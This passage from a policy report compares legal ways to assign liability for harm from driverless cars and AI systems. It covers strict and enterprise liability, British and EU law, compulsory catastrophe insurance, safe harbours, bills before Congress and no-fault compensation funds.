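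Making a company pay for every injury crash would remove its incentive to shift blame. In the earlier comparison of two software versions, the company would choose Version A, with 50 injury crashes, over Version B, with 65. But with Version A it would pay for all 50 crashes instead of 10, even though other drivers caused the other 40. It would have to raise fares unless it could recover the money from those drivers' insurers.

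Talley adds that strict liability can discourage companies from adopting a safer technology if human drivers still pay only when they are careless. Suppose that taxis with human drivers cause 5 cents of harm a mile and courts find the drivers careless in 30% of cases, so the owners pay 1.5 cents. A driverless taxi with 68% fewer crashes causes less than a third of the harm, but its owner must pay for all of it, which comes to 1.6 cents. Talley also worries that pedestrians will take less care if they can collect damages however they behave, and finds that either strict liability or negligence can work if the victim's own fault reduces the payment. That defence would give companies back some of their incentive to build a good case against the pedestrian.

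In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld proposes keeping product liability but making its standard clear. Federal regulators would require a manufacturer to show through testing that its cars were at least twice as safe as ordinary ones. A manufacturer that did so and disclosed the remaining risk would not have to pay merely because a properly working car had crashed. It would still be liable for malfunctions, hacking, and designs that favoured its customers over bystanders.

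Geistfeld's rule is more predictable, which helps insurers set prices and companies decide whether to launch. But once a company has met the standard, the rule gives it little reason to improve further. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them more than five times as safe by that measure. Enterprise liability would reward Waymo for preventing further crashes much more than Geistfeld's standard would.

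Neither proposal would change much for driver assistance, because the human remains the driver. A simpler reform for those cases is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any defendant who shares the blame. Florida abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006. Under the old rule, Tesla might have had to cover much of the $86 million that the *Benavides* jury attributed to McGee. The objection is that a company with a third of the fault could have to pay nearly all of the loss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, includes joint and several liability in a model bill on the most advanced AI models. The bill would also help small firms and their customers by voiding contracts in which developers shift their liability to the businesses that use their models.

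### Britain: the insurer pays first

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 allows victims to be paid before anyone settles who was at fault. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured people, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A victim's own carelessness still reduces the payment, and a policy can exclude cover for an owner who altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

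This helps passengers and pedestrians who can't afford an expert on software. It also leaves the case against the manufacturer to an insurer that has lawyers, crash data and many similar claims. But the manufacturer bears the cost only if the insurer recovers it. British product liability law dates from 1987, and how it applies to software delivered online is unsettled. If insurers often fail to recover, car owners will pay through their premiums, and the manufacturer will lose money only if buyers avoid models that are expensive to insure.

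The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car behaves, and the car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from them can be a crime, which addresses the kind of incomplete report that Cruise made after its taxi dragged a pedestrian. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Cars that need a supervising driver fall outside both laws' rules for self-driving, so a company can still avoid these duties by selling its software as driver assistance.

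### The EU: easier proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. While a company controls a product, it also remains liable for defects that come from its updates or from its failure to supply a safety update.

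Proving a defect in software is often the hardest part of a claim, so the directive makes proof easier for victims. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

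Companies object that these rules invite speculative lawsuits. The disclosure duty also has a gap. It covers only evidence that a company already has, so a company may still benefit from not logging what its system did, unless another law requires it to keep those records.

Governments had until the same December date to write the directive into national law, and were still doing so during 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

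The directive covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a job or loan that someone lost to a biased score. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Rejected applicants therefore still depend on national discrimination law.

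### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

Trout argues that the design of an insurance mandate matters more than its existence. If the law made many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for ordinary harms, insurers would compete on price, wait to see what claims came in, and exclude the worst disasters wherever they could. The largest companies would use insurers that they own themselves, known as captives.

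Trout would instead require only the few developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer that has a high financial rating and that the developer does not own.

No such policy exists today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them not to offer much more than $500 million of cover. For a few hundred million, they would charge around 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk if the developers don't. American nuclear power has both a mutual and an insurance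 pool. A mutual could borrow engineers from the developers and would share the gains from safety research among all of them.

Schwarcz and Wolff have pressed the usual objection, that nobody can price these risks. Trout replies that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards, and that even a crude price based on the scale of a company's operations would discourage reckless expansion. Trout accepts that insurers might lobby against liability, or that governments might rely on insurers instead of building their own expertise, but thinks private standards can also lead to better public ones.

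A more awkward problem, on Trout's own analysis, is that a single insurer covering the whole industry can keep its payouts down by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry. Trout prefers strict liability for this reason, so the mandate would work best after a change in the law that may never come. The mandate also covers only disasters, so it would do nothing for the patient with missed sepsis or the applicant with a bad score. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary business risks. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars in AI cover by 2030 if they pooled their data on incidents, but they think the worst catastrophes would still need a mutual insurer, government support or both.

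### Safe harbours and limits on liability

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as an incentive that governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In principle, if a company couldn't lose a lawsuit over its own safety analysis, it would no longer have the fear that seems to have ended analyses like the Ivey memo.

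A company might gain immunity by publishing information without making its product safer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers whose tools help doctors and other professionals if the developers published certain information about those tools. The professionals would remain responsible. Suppose that this immunity reduced the cost of a miss to the invented sepsis-alarm vendor from $5,000 to $500 in lost business. The vendor's preferred alarm threshold would rise from 9% to 50%, even if it published accurate figures on how many patients the alarm missed. A safe harbour that depended on measured results, as Geistfeld's does, would be harder to satisfy through disclosure alone.

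Florida's failed bill on driving software asked for much less in return. Under the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), the maker of such a system would not have been liable for its design, warnings or performance unless the victim proved one of four things by clear and convincing evidence:

- a known manufacturing defect in the hardware
- a breach of a federal safety standard for such systems
- use outside the conditions the system was designed for
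- fraud, or deliberate concealment of a known and dangerous defect

The third exception did not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, so under this bill the *Benavides* plaintiffs could not have won by showing that Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on a road for which it was not intended. The bill also covered fully driverless cars. It would have served its stated purpose of protecting makers from unpredictable verdicts, but it would also have greatly weakened their incentive to prevent harm. If it had cut the invented company's chance of having to pay from 70% to 5%, the $3 million software change would have saved the company $160,000 a year, or about 3 cents for each dollar of harm prevented.

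### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have proposed both increasing and reducing liability, but none of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, settling the central question in the lawsuits against OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that individuals could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A business that only used the system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. That would help small firms and shift the cost towards the company able to fix the fault.

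According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the lawsuit was filed afterwards. This would help existing victims, but it can't improve products that companies have already built, and companies will call it unfair.

Other proposals concern people who never used the product. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would do something similar for a model's unintended actions, as Transformer reported in December 2026. It would also create civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety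 Legislation* (2026).

The effect on state law may matter most, because tort law is mainly state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. If the draft also overrode ordinary injury claims, it could reduce liability even though it appears to add it. An earlier draft, the Trump America AI Act, combines a duty of care with limits on some state rules, but *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) notes that it would let states protect people further.

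Several of these plans pair liability with testing or reporting duties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues well for this pairing in its comments on one blueprint for advanced AI. Liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would back the other duties with consequences. But the blueprint only states the principle, and someone still has to turn it into a standard that courts can apply.

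### Compensation without a lawsuit

Some victims need money more than a finding of fault. Since 1988, Americans injured by certain vaccines have been able to collect from a federal fund without proving that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A similar fund for medical AI would help patients whose cases lawyers turn down as too small or too hard to prove.

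The tax is the same for a safe vaccine as for a risky one, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make their vaccines safer. Trout makes the same criticism of the American oil spill fund, which relies on a fixed tax per barrel, and considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

A fund could instead charge each company for the injuries its product causes. At $100,000 for each injury crash, the charge would be 6.8 cents a mile for Waymo's cars and 37.8 cents for human drivers, based on Waymo's own figures. This charge would follow harm more closely than liability does, because it would not depend on fault or on the victim's income or access to a lawyer. But it would also make companies pay for crashes they could not have prevented, and give them a reason to underreport injuries.

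It also depends on someone counting the injuries. A fund for hospital alarms would need doctors to review random patient records, as the Harvard researchers did in New York. Even a review like that would not identify some victims, such as older people who are never shown a job advertisement. Neither a fund nor a court can compensate them individually, so a regulator has to test the system directly.
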